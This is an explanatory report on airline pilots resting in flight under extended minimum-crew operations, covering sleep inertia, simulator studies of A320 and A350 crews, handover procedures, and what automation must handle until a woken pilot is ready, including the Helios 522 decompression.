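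The estimated duration of inertia also depends on when researchers tested people. Several studies at the upper end of the range tested people five minutes after waking and not again until 35 minutes, so participants might have recovered at any time in between. Most studies counted inertia as over when researchers could no longer find a statistically significant difference from normal performance, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. People also had not always recovered fully when inertia was counted as over. The review puts inertia at 20 minutes in the wildfire experiment, but the volunteers were still below their best when the experiment ended at 30 minutes.

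Of the 70 studies, 68 took place in laboratories and 66 used healthy adults from no particular occupation. None tested airline pilots. The one study with a simulated flying task found no impairment, but it began the task 25 minutes after waking, so it did not measure flying performance in the first few minutes. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep inertia in aviation*, reviewed much of the same literature and concluded that the results could not be combined statistically and that applying them to pilots was "hypothetical". Other reviewers give somewhat different ranges for how long sleep inertia lasts. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* puts the usual duration at 15 to 30 minutes but cites research in which performance took up to two hours to settle, even after a full night's sleep.

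A simple formula illustrates what happens before the 35 minutes are up. If impairment fades quickly at first and then more slowly, as many biological effects do, it follows an exponential curve:

*D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/τ)*

Here D₀ is the impairment at the moment of waking, D(t) is what remains after t minutes, and τ (tau) is the time constant, the time in which about 63% of the impairment disappears. If 5% remains at 35 minutes, τ is 35 divided by the natural logarithm of 20, or about 11.7 minutes. This example uses an assumed end point, not a measured curve.

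Two of the reviewed studies did fit time constants to people's performance after a night's sleep, and both found slower recovery. The time constant was 18 minutes for a test of short-term memory in one study and 70 minutes for adding numbers in the other.

| Minutes after waking | Impairment remaining, illustration (τ = 11.7) | With the memory test's τ of 18 | With the addition test's τ of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
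| 4 | 71% | 80% | 94% |
| 15 | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 75% |
| 35 | 5% | 14% | 61% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because every other study in the review that used mental arithmetic found that inertia ended within about half an hour. The percentages are shares of the initial impairment, so their importance depends on how impaired the pilot was on waking. On the illustrative curve, a pilot whose performance was 50% below normal on waking would still be about 14% below normal after 15 minutes, while one who woke 10% below normal would hardly notice the remaining impairment.

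Whichever of the three columns has the right time constant, a pilot who has been awake for four minutes still has most of the impairment they had on waking.

### An engine fire four minutes after waking

The German Aerospace Center put airline pilots in that position in a moving simulator with an Airbus A320 cockpit (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*). Ten crews were to fly twice, once with an early waking and once without, so that each crew could be compared with itself. After ten months of recruiting, the Center had only five crews, and each took part once. The pilots were paid only their expenses, and eMCO is a sensitive subject among them.

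The crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. At six they took over a simulated flight from Munich to Cape Verde that was already in cruise. Half an hour later the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat with an eye mask and earplugs, and the captain flew alone.

For three crews, a controller called after 67 minutes to say that the destination airport had closed. The experiment's rules then required the captain to end the segment and wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The researchers added the closure so that the first officer would be awake but still groggy when the fire began. Without it, the captain might have dealt with the fire before the first officer was properly awake.

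The other two crews completed the planned 150-minute segment. Their first officers woke 20 minutes before it ended, and the same closure and fire came about an hour after they woke.

| Action, in minutes after the fire began (average) | Two crews, first officer awake for about an hour | Three crews, first officer awake for about four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the engine's thrust lever to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
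| Pressed the engine's fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Released the first fire extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Released the second fire extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Both groups performed the urgent actions in similar times. The large difference in the last row comes mainly from one crew that took 11 minutes to complete this non-urgent step.

One of the three first officers whose sleep had been cut short did not think he was fit to act. His captain carried out both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as best he could. He put the fire out, but said afterwards that it had taken more effort. (One passage of the report assigns this crew to the undisturbed group, which must be a slip, since it refers to three crews and that group had two.)

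#### Why the result does not show that inertia is harmless

A test of three crews could easily miss even a common problem. If inertia led to a serious mistake in one out of five such emergencies, an intolerable rate for an airline, all three crews would still avoid serious mistakes about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the first officer who declined to act counts as a failure, the failure rate in this experiment was one in three.

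The first officers also had a fairly gentle awakening. The researchers have sleep recordings for only two of the three, because the equipment failed for the other. These two slept for 38 minutes on average, with only about three minutes of deep sleep, and both woke from the lightest stage. They woke after half past seven in the morning, past the body clock's low point. A pilot who had slept for two hours and woke at four might do much worse.

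The times in the table are for the whole crew, and the captain had been awake throughout. He could start the procedure, prompt the first officer or take over the first officer's share of the work, as one captain did. If the alarm sounded because the captain had collapsed, the first officer would not have this help. Pilots also rehearse engine fires, and drilled skills were the ones that held up in the reservists. The harder part of the scenario was choosing a new destination when none of the alternatives was good. Fischer and colleagues did not analyse those choices because there were too few crews to give reliable results.

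They also say their measure is limited because sleep inertia generally affects speed less than accuracy, and they cite the 2023 review for this. The review found that inertia affects speed more. Timing the crews was therefore a better choice than they suggest, although it could not show whether anyone had made a poor decision quickly.

#### The captains were not in good shape either

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, rating themselves at least 7 on a 1-to-9 sleepiness scale. Several thought they had slipped into microsleeps. One said he would soon have ended the segment himself if the airport had not closed. Another suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

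Consideration for the sleeper made this worse. To avoid disturbing the other pilot, the captains moved less, and called the cabin crew and controllers less often, than they would have liked. After the airport closed, one captain deliberately worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up. Doing so uses up time that the flight may need, and the captain wondered afterwards whether eMCO might lead pilots into unsafe decisions.

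The experiment had no crew flying the same route with both pilots on duty, so it is unclear how much of the captains' fatigue came from being alone. They had started the day short of sleep and could not have their usual coffee or snacks to stay alert. Of the two first officers who slept through the full segment, one was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards, and the other was just as tired as his.

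### Does an emergency wake people faster?

Emergency workers often say adrenaline gets them going at once, and the pilots in the A320 simulator found the closed airport and the fire "quite alerting". Most of the laboratory studies woke people calmly and gave them a dull test, so if fear cancels sleep inertia, their results overstate how impaired a pilot woken in an emergency would be.

Tomzig and colleagues tested something closer to an emergency. After a short night, 24 people napped for up to an hour in an automated car in a driving simulator. A warning then told them to take over within 30 seconds, and they took about 16 on average. Just after taking over, people woken from anything deeper than the lightest sleep had a heart rate nearly ten beats a minute higher than when they had already been awake. But during the takeover their brains also produced more of the slow waves typical of sleep,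 and the people with higher heart rates felt sleepier. An earlier analysis of the same drives found that they also made more driving errors.

The result also gives the pilots some support. By half a minute after the takeover, Tomzig and colleagues no longer found a significant difference in brain waves or heart rate between the drivers who had been asleep and those who had not. The urgency may have helped the drivers who had been asleep. But only three of the awakenings were from the deepest sleep, and a normal brain recording does not show that a person can choose a diversion airport.

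Two experiments on exercise tested the hormonal explanation more directly. In the first, people who had slept from midnight until two sprinted on an exercise bike for 30 seconds as soon as they got up. The sprint raised their level of noradrenaline, a hormone closely related to adrenaline, and they felt less sleepy. In the second, the same team used similar sprints and also tested performance. People again felt less sleepy but did no better on the tests. If an emergency has the same effect, it could make pilots more confident that they are fit to fly without improving their performance.

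Another team woke two groups of people at four in the morning. They woke one group gently and the other with an alarm, after which the alarm group had to put on a firefighter's jacket and shoes and hurry to another room. The two groups performed equally well. Neither showed any inertia at the first test, seven minutes after waking, so the experiment could not show whether hurrying had helped.

The fear caused by a real fire at 37,000 feet might wake a pilot more effectively than any of this, but no laboratory can ethically frighten people that much. Such fear might also overwhelm a pilot, as the shock of losing the airspeed readings seems to have overwhelmed the co-pilots of Air France 447, who were wide awake. Operators have no evidence that would justify relying on adrenaline to make a newly woken pilot alert.

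### Shortening the inertia

In their review, Fischer and colleagues scored possible remedies on their effect, the quality of the evidence and how practical they would be in a cockpit. Short naps and caffeine both received the full six points, and light received five. Nobody has tested any of them in an aircraft.

In experiments, naps of up to 20 minutes produced no measurable sleep inertia by day or night, while naps of 30 minutes or more did. But a 20-minute nap would leave most of a 150-minute segment unused, and its benefit would not last as long as that of a longer sleep. To reduce fatigue for the rest of the flight, Fischer and colleagues suggest sleeping for an hour or more. Limiting nap length would also not help much in an emergency, because the length of the sleep would depend on when the trouble started. A pilot who planned to sleep for two hours might be woken after 15 minutes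 or after 90.

Caffeine reduced sleep inertia in all five studies that tested it. In one, people on a simulated night shift drank 200 milligrams, roughly two cups of coffee, just before a half-hour nap that ended at 4 a.m., and showed no impairment on waking. They also slept about ten minutes less than people who drank decaffeinated coffee and had no deep sleep, so the shorter, lighter nap may explain part of the benefit. Taking caffeine before sleep would suit a short rest better than a long one. Caffeine gum chewed on waking took six to 12 minutes to help soldiers, which is too long for a pilot who faces an engine fire four minutes after waking. Half of a dose is still in the body after five or six hours, which could disrupt the pilot's next sleep. Airlines also cannot oblige pilots to take caffeine.

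The evidence for the other remedies is thinner.

| Remedy | What experiments found | Difficulty in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-enriched light on waking | Fewer lapses of attention after deep sleep at night, but no faster reactions | Can shift the body clock and harm later sleep |
| Red light | Through a mask during sleep, it made inertia milder. Through goggles afterwards, it made inertia pass sooner | The pilot has to wear the mask or goggles |
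| Light that brightens gradually before waking | People felt less sleepy, but only one of two studies found better performance | Needs about half an hour's notice |
| Loud, steady noise on waking | Removed an impairment that otherwise lasted nine to 15 minutes | Could interfere with speech and warnings |
| Cold towel on the face and a fan | Better performance for the first ten minutes after a short daytime rest | Only one small comparison supports it |
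| Five minutes of breathing and movement exercises | Faster reactions and fewer lapses within about 20 minutes | Occupies the pilot for the first five minutes |

Beauchamps and colleagues, one of whom works for Airbus, tested the exercises on 42 people in three groups. In the hardest trial, the participants stayed awake until four in the morning and slept until seven. One group then did deep breathing, arm and shoulder rotations and squats, another memorised numbers, and a control group tapped a key. The exercise group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the control group and had about two fewer lapses in a three-minute test. Memorising numbers helped too, but less consistently.

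Forty-nine milliseconds would make no practical difference to a pilot. The reduction in lapses matters more, because a lapse is a failure to respond promptly. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, because each group had only 14 people, everyone knew which treatment they were getting, and the exercise group had practised the routine every morning for a week. Five minutes of exercise would also suit a planned change of pilots much better than an emergency.

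Fischer and colleagues suggest that alerting light or sound could switch on automatically, so that a groggy pilot would have to turn it off rather than remember to turn it on. A treatment that makes pilots feel more awake than they are would be worse than none, and exercise and gradual light have both done this in some experiments.

The design of the alarm has had less attention. A firefighter quoted in *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* once woke up holding a pager, after pressing its button and going straight back to sleep. A safer alarm for eMCO would continue until the pilot had done something that a half-asleep person can't easily do, such as answer a question or leave the bunk. The sound may also matter. In one study in people's homes, a melodic alarm led to fewer lapses than a plain one but did not make people react faster. Research on vibrating alarms found that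 continuous vibration was the most arousing. A vibrating alarm would be useful for a pilot wearing earplugs, as all the first officers in the A320 simulator were.

### A fixed wait or the pilot's own judgement

If nothing is urgent, the simplest remedy for sleep inertia is to wait, as in the 20-minute recovery period after controlled rest and the 20-minute wait in the simulator. Some of the simulator pilots thought that sitting for 20 minutes without talking to each other was artificial and suggested that conversation would wake the sleeper sooner, but nobody has tested this.

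On the illustrative curve, 18% of the impairment remains 20 minutes after waking and 5% remains after 35 minutes. Waking the pilot 35 minutes before a planned changeover, rather than 20, would reduce the time available for sleep in a 150-minute segment from 130 minutes to 115. That is a small loss of sleep for a pilot who takes over at the end of a short night, although even 35 minutes would not have been enough for the people in the sleep-restriction experiment.

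How ready pilots feel is a poor guide to when they should report for duty. In 23 of the 30 studies that measured both, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. The mismatch went in both directions, but nine studies found people who performed worse after waking without feeling sleepier. In another study, people rated their performance as better after a nap when it had not changed. None of the 42 people in the exercise trial rated their sleepiness as high as 7, the level EASA treats as operationally relevant, even though some were reacting more slowly and missing signals.

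This evidence is a reason to distrust pilots who say they are fit, but not those who say they are unfit. The first officer who declined to help with the engine fire may have prevented a mistake. An airline could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait that pilots may extend but not shorten. A three-minute reaction test at the end of the wait could catch a pilot who felt fit but was still slow, though it would not test judgement.

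None of this helps when the resting pilot is needed immediately. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, or if the pilot flying has collapsed, the resting pilot has to act within the first few minutes, while most of the impairment remains.

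## Handing control back to a pilot who has been away

A pilot can recover fully from sleep inertia and still be unfit to take over, because they do not know what the aircraft has been doing for the past two hours. Someone who has neither controlled nor followed the flight, and so lacks current knowledge of it, is **out of the loop**. This happens to anyone who leaves the cockpit for long enough, whether or not they sleep.

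### Why taking over needs more than an alert pilot

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem mainly in industrial plants. People who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up what Bainbridge called working storage, the predictions and decisions they had already drawn from the instrument readings and would need later. An operator who must take over quickly from automation has no such store and can act only "on the basis of minimum information".

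Her operators were awake when they arrived. A pilot who has just woken has to build the same store of information while groggy, so the delay from grogginess may partly add to the delay from building that store.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, yet lack of practice has made them less skilled. Calling in a more experienced colleague does not solve this if the colleague is also out of practice. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A plant can sometimes shut itself down while people work out what is wrong, but somebody or something has to keep an aircraft stable.

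In *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to Lisanne Bainbridge's earlier paper of the same name, Strauch describes an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. The European research project Man4Gen started from similar evidence that airline pilots sometimes struggle to switch quickly from monitoring reliable systems to making decisions and flying by hand. Those pilots had at least been monitoring the flight, whereas a pilot returning from a bunk has not.

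A returning pilot has four things to rebuild.

| What the pilot must know | Examples | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| State | Altitude, speed, fuel, active modes, failed systems | On the instruments and status pages |
| History | Which fault came first, what the other pilot switched off, what a controller said | Partly in message lists, largely in the other pilot's memory |
| Intentions | What the automation will do next, and what the other pilot is trying to achieve | In the FMS and the other pilot's head |
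| Options | Which airports are open, within reach and have a long enough runway | Spread over weather reports, notices and landing calculations |

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested how crews manage this handover. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone.

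Instead of having the captains sleep, a researcher took each one to a briefing room or a coffee bar. He was back in his seat between one and four minutes after the pilot flying pressed the call button. To simulate sleep inertia, the procedure barred him from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Until then he could only study the displays and talk through the situation with his colleague. The researchers did not step in if he broke the rule.

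The first scenario was a medical case off Portugal, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. After 10 minutes the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger, and after 20 minutes they reported that he was unconscious. At 30 minutes he had come round and a doctor on board thought he was stable, but five minutes later the doctor wanted to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, strong winds restricted and then closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. The pilot flying received the notice on paper while alone, so the captain would not know about it unless he was told or went looking.

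In the second scenario, a hydraulic system overheated as the aircraft headed out over the North Atlantic on its way from Munich to San Francisco. The pilot flying had to switch off the system's pumps. When the captain sat down again, the other hydraulic system began to lose fluid, which left the aircraft relying on its electrical backup. The warning screen showed a red instruction to land as soon as possible. Scotland and Iceland were about equally far away, and the autopilot still worked.

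| | Medical case | Double hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| When the pilot flying called the captain | Four after the first or second cabin call, five after the last | All within four minutes of the first caution |
| Mental demand on the pilot flying before the captain resumed duty (median, 0 to 10) | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Captains who acted before the 15 minutes were up | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Captain's rating of his own awareness while waiting (median) | 49.6 | 46.9 |
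| Pilot flying's rating of his own awareness in the same phase (median) | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Different airports finally chosen by the nine crews | 5 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the captains rated their own awareness higher than the pilots who had been there throughout rated theirs, even though the captains had missed the start of the trouble. Rutten and colleagues take this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly. Several captains agreed, and said that two buttons, which recall past warnings and show the status of the aircraft's systems, had made catching up easy.

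But the questionnaire cannot really settle this. It calculates awareness as

*awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

where demand is how complicated and changeable the situation seems, and supply is the attention a person has available for it. A captain who sits and watches can therefore outscore a busy colleague who understands the flight equally well. People also cannot rate their ignorance of something they have not noticed. In the hydraulic case the captains' median fell to 38.6 once they were back on duty, perhaps because they then had to use what they thought they knew.

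Some captains did say they could see the situation but not what their colleague had done before they arrived. The A350 had also diagnosed both faults for them. Several crews thought unreliable airspeed would have been much harder to sort out, though they considered it very unlikely on this aircraft.

Rutten and colleagues call their study qualitative, meaning that it can identify hazards but not estimate how often they would occur. Everyone knew that the rest would end early, and no comparison crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout.

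### Deciding alone or waiting

In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and complete the 15 minutes. Four of those eight crews later switched to a different airport.

One pilot flying had turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He realised this only when he explained events to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead. The detour would have added a few minutes, but the crew might have been much busier if they had found out during the approach.

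The other three changes came after the hydraulic failure and were less clearly improvements. One crew replaced Prestwick with Shannon, where the runway was longer and the weather better. The other two switched from Prestwick and Keflavik to London, about an hour further on, despite the red instruction to land as soon as possible. Crews who chose London had calculated that they needed more than 3,400 metres of runway because they left out reverse thrust, which still worked. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the crews had left it out deliberately, as an extra margin, or had forgotten it. A second pilot makes it more likely that somebody questions a decision, but the new decision can be worse.

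Waiting for the captain can delay the landing. After the hydraulic failure, one pilot flying continued towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, until the captain was allowed to act. If the best airport lies directly behind, a 15-minute wait adds about 30 minutes to the flight, because the aircraft has to cover the same distance back. A 35-minute wait, the longer allowance for sleep inertia, would add about 70 minutes.

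In the debriefing, a first officer said that the decision to divert was not his to make, but that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time". Captains insisted on being involved because they are responsible for the flight, although they admitted that some senior first officers already divert without waking them.

One way to ease the dilemma is to separate actions the crew can undo from those they cannot. A pilot alone can turn towards an airport both pilots agreed on beforehand, and the crew can still change the plan 15 minutes later. Rutten and colleagues suggest that discussing diversion airports before the segment could be a condition for letting the pilot flying start a diversion alone. For an action the crew cannot undo, such as shutting down an engine, the options are to wait for the second pilot, have a computer check the action first, or automate it.

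A lone pilot also loses the cross-check on small slips. Seconds after the first hydraulic fault, one pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot. He noticed only because this set off a second warning, and he quickly re-engaged the autopilot. He blamed his workload. A colleague might have seen the slip at once, but here the warning was enough. However, no warning sounds when a pilot enters a plausible but wrong heading, or picks an airport that has closed. In their final report for EASA, Rutten and colleagues expect computers to check some predictable tasks, but they found no general replacement for the second pilot's cross-check.

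### Who wants to wake the captain?

The pilot on duty may be reluctant to wake the one who is resting. Almost all the pilots in the A350 study mentioned peer pressure. They said nobody wants to wake a colleague for nothing, and first officers said it would be worse if that colleague was the captain. In the medical case, one pilot said that deciding whether to wake his colleague "took quite a lot of mental capacity". Others said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight.

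The pilots expected first officers to call the other pilot early, senior first officers to call later and captains to call last. If this is right, the people best able to cope alone are also the most likely to delay the call until they already have a lot to do. In the medical case, the pilots who called early did so to avoid this build-up of work, and they tended to have less to do alone.

Airlines could add to the pressure if they ever used eMCO to plan flights up to the limit of permitted duty time. Ending a segment early could then put the destination out of reach, so deciding to wake the captain could mean deciding to divert.

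Clear criteria for ending the segment help pilots decide when to call the captain. The checklist listed an amber caution with a single chime as a reason to end the segment, and all nine pilots called the captain within four minutes of the hydraulic fault. The procedure left the medical case to their judgement, and the calls came between 12 and 38 minutes into the run. But a long list of compulsory triggers would wake people unnecessarily, as an oversensitive incapacitation detector would.

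#### The 15 minutes that most captains did not wait

Each captain returned to duty twice, and 11 of the captains' 18 returns broke the waiting rule. Some captains calculated landing distances, others changed entries in the FMS, and in most of the 11 returns the captain joined in the decision. The quickest captain was back on duty less than three minutes after the call. Pilots called the fixed wait artificial, and three wanted the returning pilot to judge his own readiness.

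They had spent the break awake and were not groggy, so the figure does not predict what pilots woken from deep sleep would do. But it suggests that captains find it hard to hold back while a first officer handles an emergency. Guidance on controlled rest from the Honourable Company of Air Pilots already allows for this by waiving the usual post-waking wait in abnormal or emergency situations.

A rule that pilots break whenever it matters is a poor safeguard. A more realistic rule might let the returning pilot do simple, checkable jobs straight away, such as reading a checklist aloud, but delay any decisions that cannot be undone. Rutten and colleagues take a similar view in their final report. They call for guidelines on which information and decisions a waking pilot can safely handle, and assume that in a fire the pilot flying may give the other pilot tasks immediately.

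### A handover in six steps

European rules do not prescribe what pilots must tell each other after an in-flight rest. The guidance on controlled rest recommends only an appropriate briefing. In the earlier A320 trial with sleeping first officers, the crews had no handover procedure and found it difficult to work together again after an early waking. The two simulator studies suggest the following order for the handover.

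1. **Call the resting pilot.** The trigger can be an event on the checklist, an alarm from a detector or the pilot flying's own judgement. This step has failed if the resting pilot arrives when the decision is already overdue, or does not arrive at all. An intruder in the cabin, for instance, could block the way from the rest area to the cockpit, so the pilot flying needs some confirmation that help is coming.

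2. **Complete the immediate actions.** The pilot flying keeps control of the aircraft and finishes the urgent items before explaining anything. One pilot in the A350 study did the first of these before pressing the call button, because he thought they mattered more than waking the captain a few seconds earlier. Signs of failure are a half-finished checklist or an unexpected mode, such as an autopilot that nobody meant to disconnect.

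3. **Review the displays in silence.** The returning pilot reads the warnings, system status, route, fuel, weather and messages without interrupting. Some pilots flying were glad of the quiet. A returning pilot who reaches for the controls, or who feels well informed but cannot say what has changed since leaving, has not finished this step.

4. **Brief.** The pilot flying describes events in order, including actions already taken, present intentions and anything still uncertain. The returning pilot then repeats the main points, so that both can hear what is missing. The commonest failure is to skip the briefing. After the hydraulic failure, the researchers recorded a formal end-of-segment briefing for only three of the nine crews, although others had talked through the status pages earlier. In the medical case, two crews held none and a third never finished.

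5. **Decide together.** Several airlines use a scheme called FORDEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision and check. The crew works through it afresh, even if the aircraft has already turned. If the pilots start with the chosen airport and collect reasons for it, they are only confirming a decision. Some crews in the study used no recognisable scheme.

6. **Transfer duties aloud.** Both pilots state who is flying, who is monitoring and from what moment. Otherwise each may think that the other is watching the aircraft. In two of the hydraulic runs, the researchers found it hard to say when the captain had resumed his duties, even with a video recording.

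In an urgent handover, the crew will have to cut some of this short. The most important part to keep is probably the first half of the briefing, which covers what has already happened, because a returning pilot can read the aircraft's state from the displays but may have no other way to learn what a colleague has done. The captain who returned to the cockpit of Air France 447 never received such an account.

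### When the briefing passes on the mistake

A good briefing can also spread an error. The pilot who headed for Lisbon found his mistake by talking it through, but the captain seems to have accepted Lisbon at first. Rutten and colleagues link the captain's low rating of his own performance to a request for radar guidance to the closed airport. In another crew, the captain returned early in the medical case and first proposed Lisbon himself, because he had missed the notice about it.

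Some captains in the study began catching up by reviewing the displays alone, which gave them an independent view but little insight into their colleague's reasoning. In other crews, the pilot flying explained everything from the start, which supplied the history but could bias the captain towards the first diagnosis. Reviewing the displays silently first lets the captain form his own view before hearing the other pilot's. He might also name the likely fault and the best airport before the briefing, since a disagreement at that point is useful.

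Talking aloud also helps before the captain returns. Several of the pilots flying read the checklist and status page aloud while alone. Rutten and colleagues compare this to "rubber duck" debugging, in which programmers find their own errors by explaining their code to a toy duck.

### What displays could add

The pilots and researchers proposed several aids. Each would help with a different part of what the returning pilot has to rebuild.

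An **event-history display** would summarise how the important values had changed while the pilot rested. One captain suggested showing it in a box on the resting pilot's main screen. This record can include text messages from air traffic control, but a spoken clearance may exist only in the memory of the pilot who heard it. Rutten and colleagues therefore think eMCO might have to require text links with controllers.

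**Suggested diversion airports** would help the pilot compare options. Software could compare weather, runway conditions and landing distances, and allow for failed systems. In the A350 simulator, pilots had to enter the hydraulic failure by hand into the tablet-like computer that calculates landing distances, although some airlines already have an automatic link. Such software might have ruled out Lisbon at once. But the nine crews chose five different airports in the medical case, so there was no obvious right answer, and a pilot alone at night may simply accept the first name on the list. The software would work better as a second opinion if the pilot had to enter a choice before seeing its suggestions.

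A third aid would show how close the automation is to its limits. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, criticise autopilots that disengage when they can no longer cope, since this may bring the pilot back "at the worst possible time". They measure what the automation still has in reserve. For each control surface, or other actuator, this is

*reserve = 1 − |u| / u_max*

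where u is the present control input and u_max is its limit. An autopilot that is using 90% of the available movement to hold the aircraft level has a reserve of 0.1, even though the flight path looks perfectly normal. In simulations with an airline pilot and several students, people who used this measure kept the aircraft closer to its intended path. For eMCO, a shrinking reserve could also trigger the call to the resting pilot while the aircraft was still under control, which would deal with some of the hidden faults that worried Bainbridge.

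Adding screens does not always help. Bainbridge advised that operators should not have to switch between displays to get the information they need for a single decision. She also warned that a display designed for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones.

### When the machine is the only witness

All 18 handovers in the A350 study were between two conscious pilots. If the pilot flying has collapsed or fallen asleep, the returning pilot has no one to ask. The Batik Air captain had to take over this way when he woke to find his colleague asleep and the aircraft off course. A pilot sleeping alone on a single-pilot airliner would have to do so every time. Such a takeover is even less like today's long-haul relief, in which, as Simons and colleagues point out, pilots have ample time to wake up and two are always in the cockpit.

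The six steps then change. Only the returning pilot can take the immediate actions, so these have to come before the review, perhaps within a minute of waking. That pilot must also tell air traffic control about the emergency, and may have to keep an unconscious colleague clear of the controls. No one is there to give a briefing or check the pilot's decision.

The aircraft's records can replace part of the missing account. They can show that somebody changed the route at 03:10, but not that a controller had asked for the change or that the pilot was already confused. If the automation acted on a false sensor reading or an outdated cruise altitude, a summary based on the same data will repeat the error and still look consistent. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) calls for automated systems to indicate their states, transitions and potential problems clearly. For a pilot alone in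 the cockpit, a useful summary would also show where each important value came from, who or what last changed it, and whether an independent instrument agreed.

A briefing from a drowsy or partly incapacitated colleague can be worse than no briefing, because if it is fluent but mistaken, it sounds like a correct one. If a detector raised the alarm, the returning pilot should therefore take over the controls before discussing the colleague's account, and should check that account against the instruments.

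## What the aircraft must do by itself until a pilot is ready

Rutten and colleagues conclude that if the pilot on watch collapses or falls asleep, the automation must keep the aircraft under safe control until the other pilot takes over. The difficulty depends on how long the other pilot takes to do so and what goes wrong in the meantime.

### How long the aircraft is on its own

| Step | Fast case (minutes) | Slow case (minutes) | Basis |
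|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that nobody is on watch | 1.5 | 4 | Average and slowest times for a colleague in the 1971 simulation |
| Sound the alarm and get the pilot into the seat | 2 | 4 | Captains in the A350 study took one to four minutes, but they were awake |
| Let sleep inertia pass | 15 | 35 | The wait in the A350 study, and the upper limit in most laboratory studies |
| Learn the state of the flight | 2 | 5 | Assumed |
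| **Total** | **20.5** | **48** | |

Some of these steps overlap. Sleep inertia starts to fade as soon as the pilot wakes, so the pilot can walk to the cockpit and study the displays while it passes. With complete overlap, the totals fall to 16.5 and 39 minutes. But a groggy pilot may take in little from the displays, so the true figures probably lie between these and the totals without overlap. If detection relied only on a cabin-crew visit every 15 minutes, the slow case would take 59 minutes.

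At 480 knots, an airliner covers eight nautical miles a minute, so it would fly 164 nautical miles in the fast case and 384 in the slow one.

| Emergency | What has to happen | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | People put on oxygen masks | 15 to 30 seconds |
| Another aircraft on a collision course | The aircraft climbs or descends | Less than a minute |
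| Loss of airspeed readings | Someone or something keeps the aircraft steady | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning on Air France 447 |
| Engine fire | Someone shuts off the engine and releases the extinguisher | Unknown, but simulator crews took about a minute |
| Closed airspace 200 nautical miles ahead | Someone chooses another route | 25 minutes |
| Closed destination on a long flight | Someone chooses another airport | Often an hour or more |

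A sleeping pilot could usually respond to the closed destination in time, but could respond to the closed airspace in time only in the fast case. The other emergencies would end, well or badly, before the pilot was ready.

### Fifteen seconds to find a mask

The air at 35,000 feet is too thin to keep a person conscious for long. Airliners therefore keep the cabin at the pressure normally found at 6,000 to 8,000 feet, as Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) explains. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure, everyone aboard has a short **time of useful consciousness** in which to recognise the problem and act.

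Published figures differ on how long a pilot can function effectively without oxygen. Rutten and colleagues cite 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet. Flight Safety Foundation's *For Lack of a Mask* gives the American regulator's average as 30 to 60 seconds, but adds that judgement begins to suffer almost immediately. The lower range is safer for planning because many people will fall short of an average.

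In that time, the resting pilot has to wake, understand the alarm, find a mask and put it on. The first officers who slept in the A320 simulator would also have had to take off an eye mask. Rutten and colleagues allow 15 seconds for all of this and say it is unclear whether someone with sleep inertia could do it.

An awake pilot on watch has a much better chance, because a mask is within reach. If that pilot gets it on, the aircraft still has a monitor even if the sleeper passes out. But if the pilot on watch has dozed off too, both may be unconscious within half a minute, and no alarm will wake them. The aircraft then has to descend by itself. Descending from 35,000 feet to 10,000 would take a little over four minutes at an assumed 6,000 feet a minute. Anyone without a mask would be unconscious for most of that time, and an operator could not count on them to fly soon afterwards.

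### Helios 522: two and a half hours on autopilot

A slow loss of pressure allows more time but is harder to recognise. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737-300 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague via Athens, with 121 people aboard. The official Greek report, AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), found that the cabin pressure selector was set to manual and that the pilots had missed this during three sets of checks. An engineer had tested the cabin for leaks that morning and may have left the selector that way. With the selector in manual, a valve stayed partly open and the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed.

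Five minutes after take-off, at about 12,000 feet, a horn warned of this. On the ground, the same horn means that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that warning. A caution light then came on, which could mean either that the electronic equipment was poorly cooled or that the passengers' oxygen masks had been released. Both happened at about the same time, and the second could not trigger the light because it was already on. The captain radioed the airline about the cooling. When a ground engineer asked him to confirm that the pressure selector was on automatic, he asked where the circuit breakers were.

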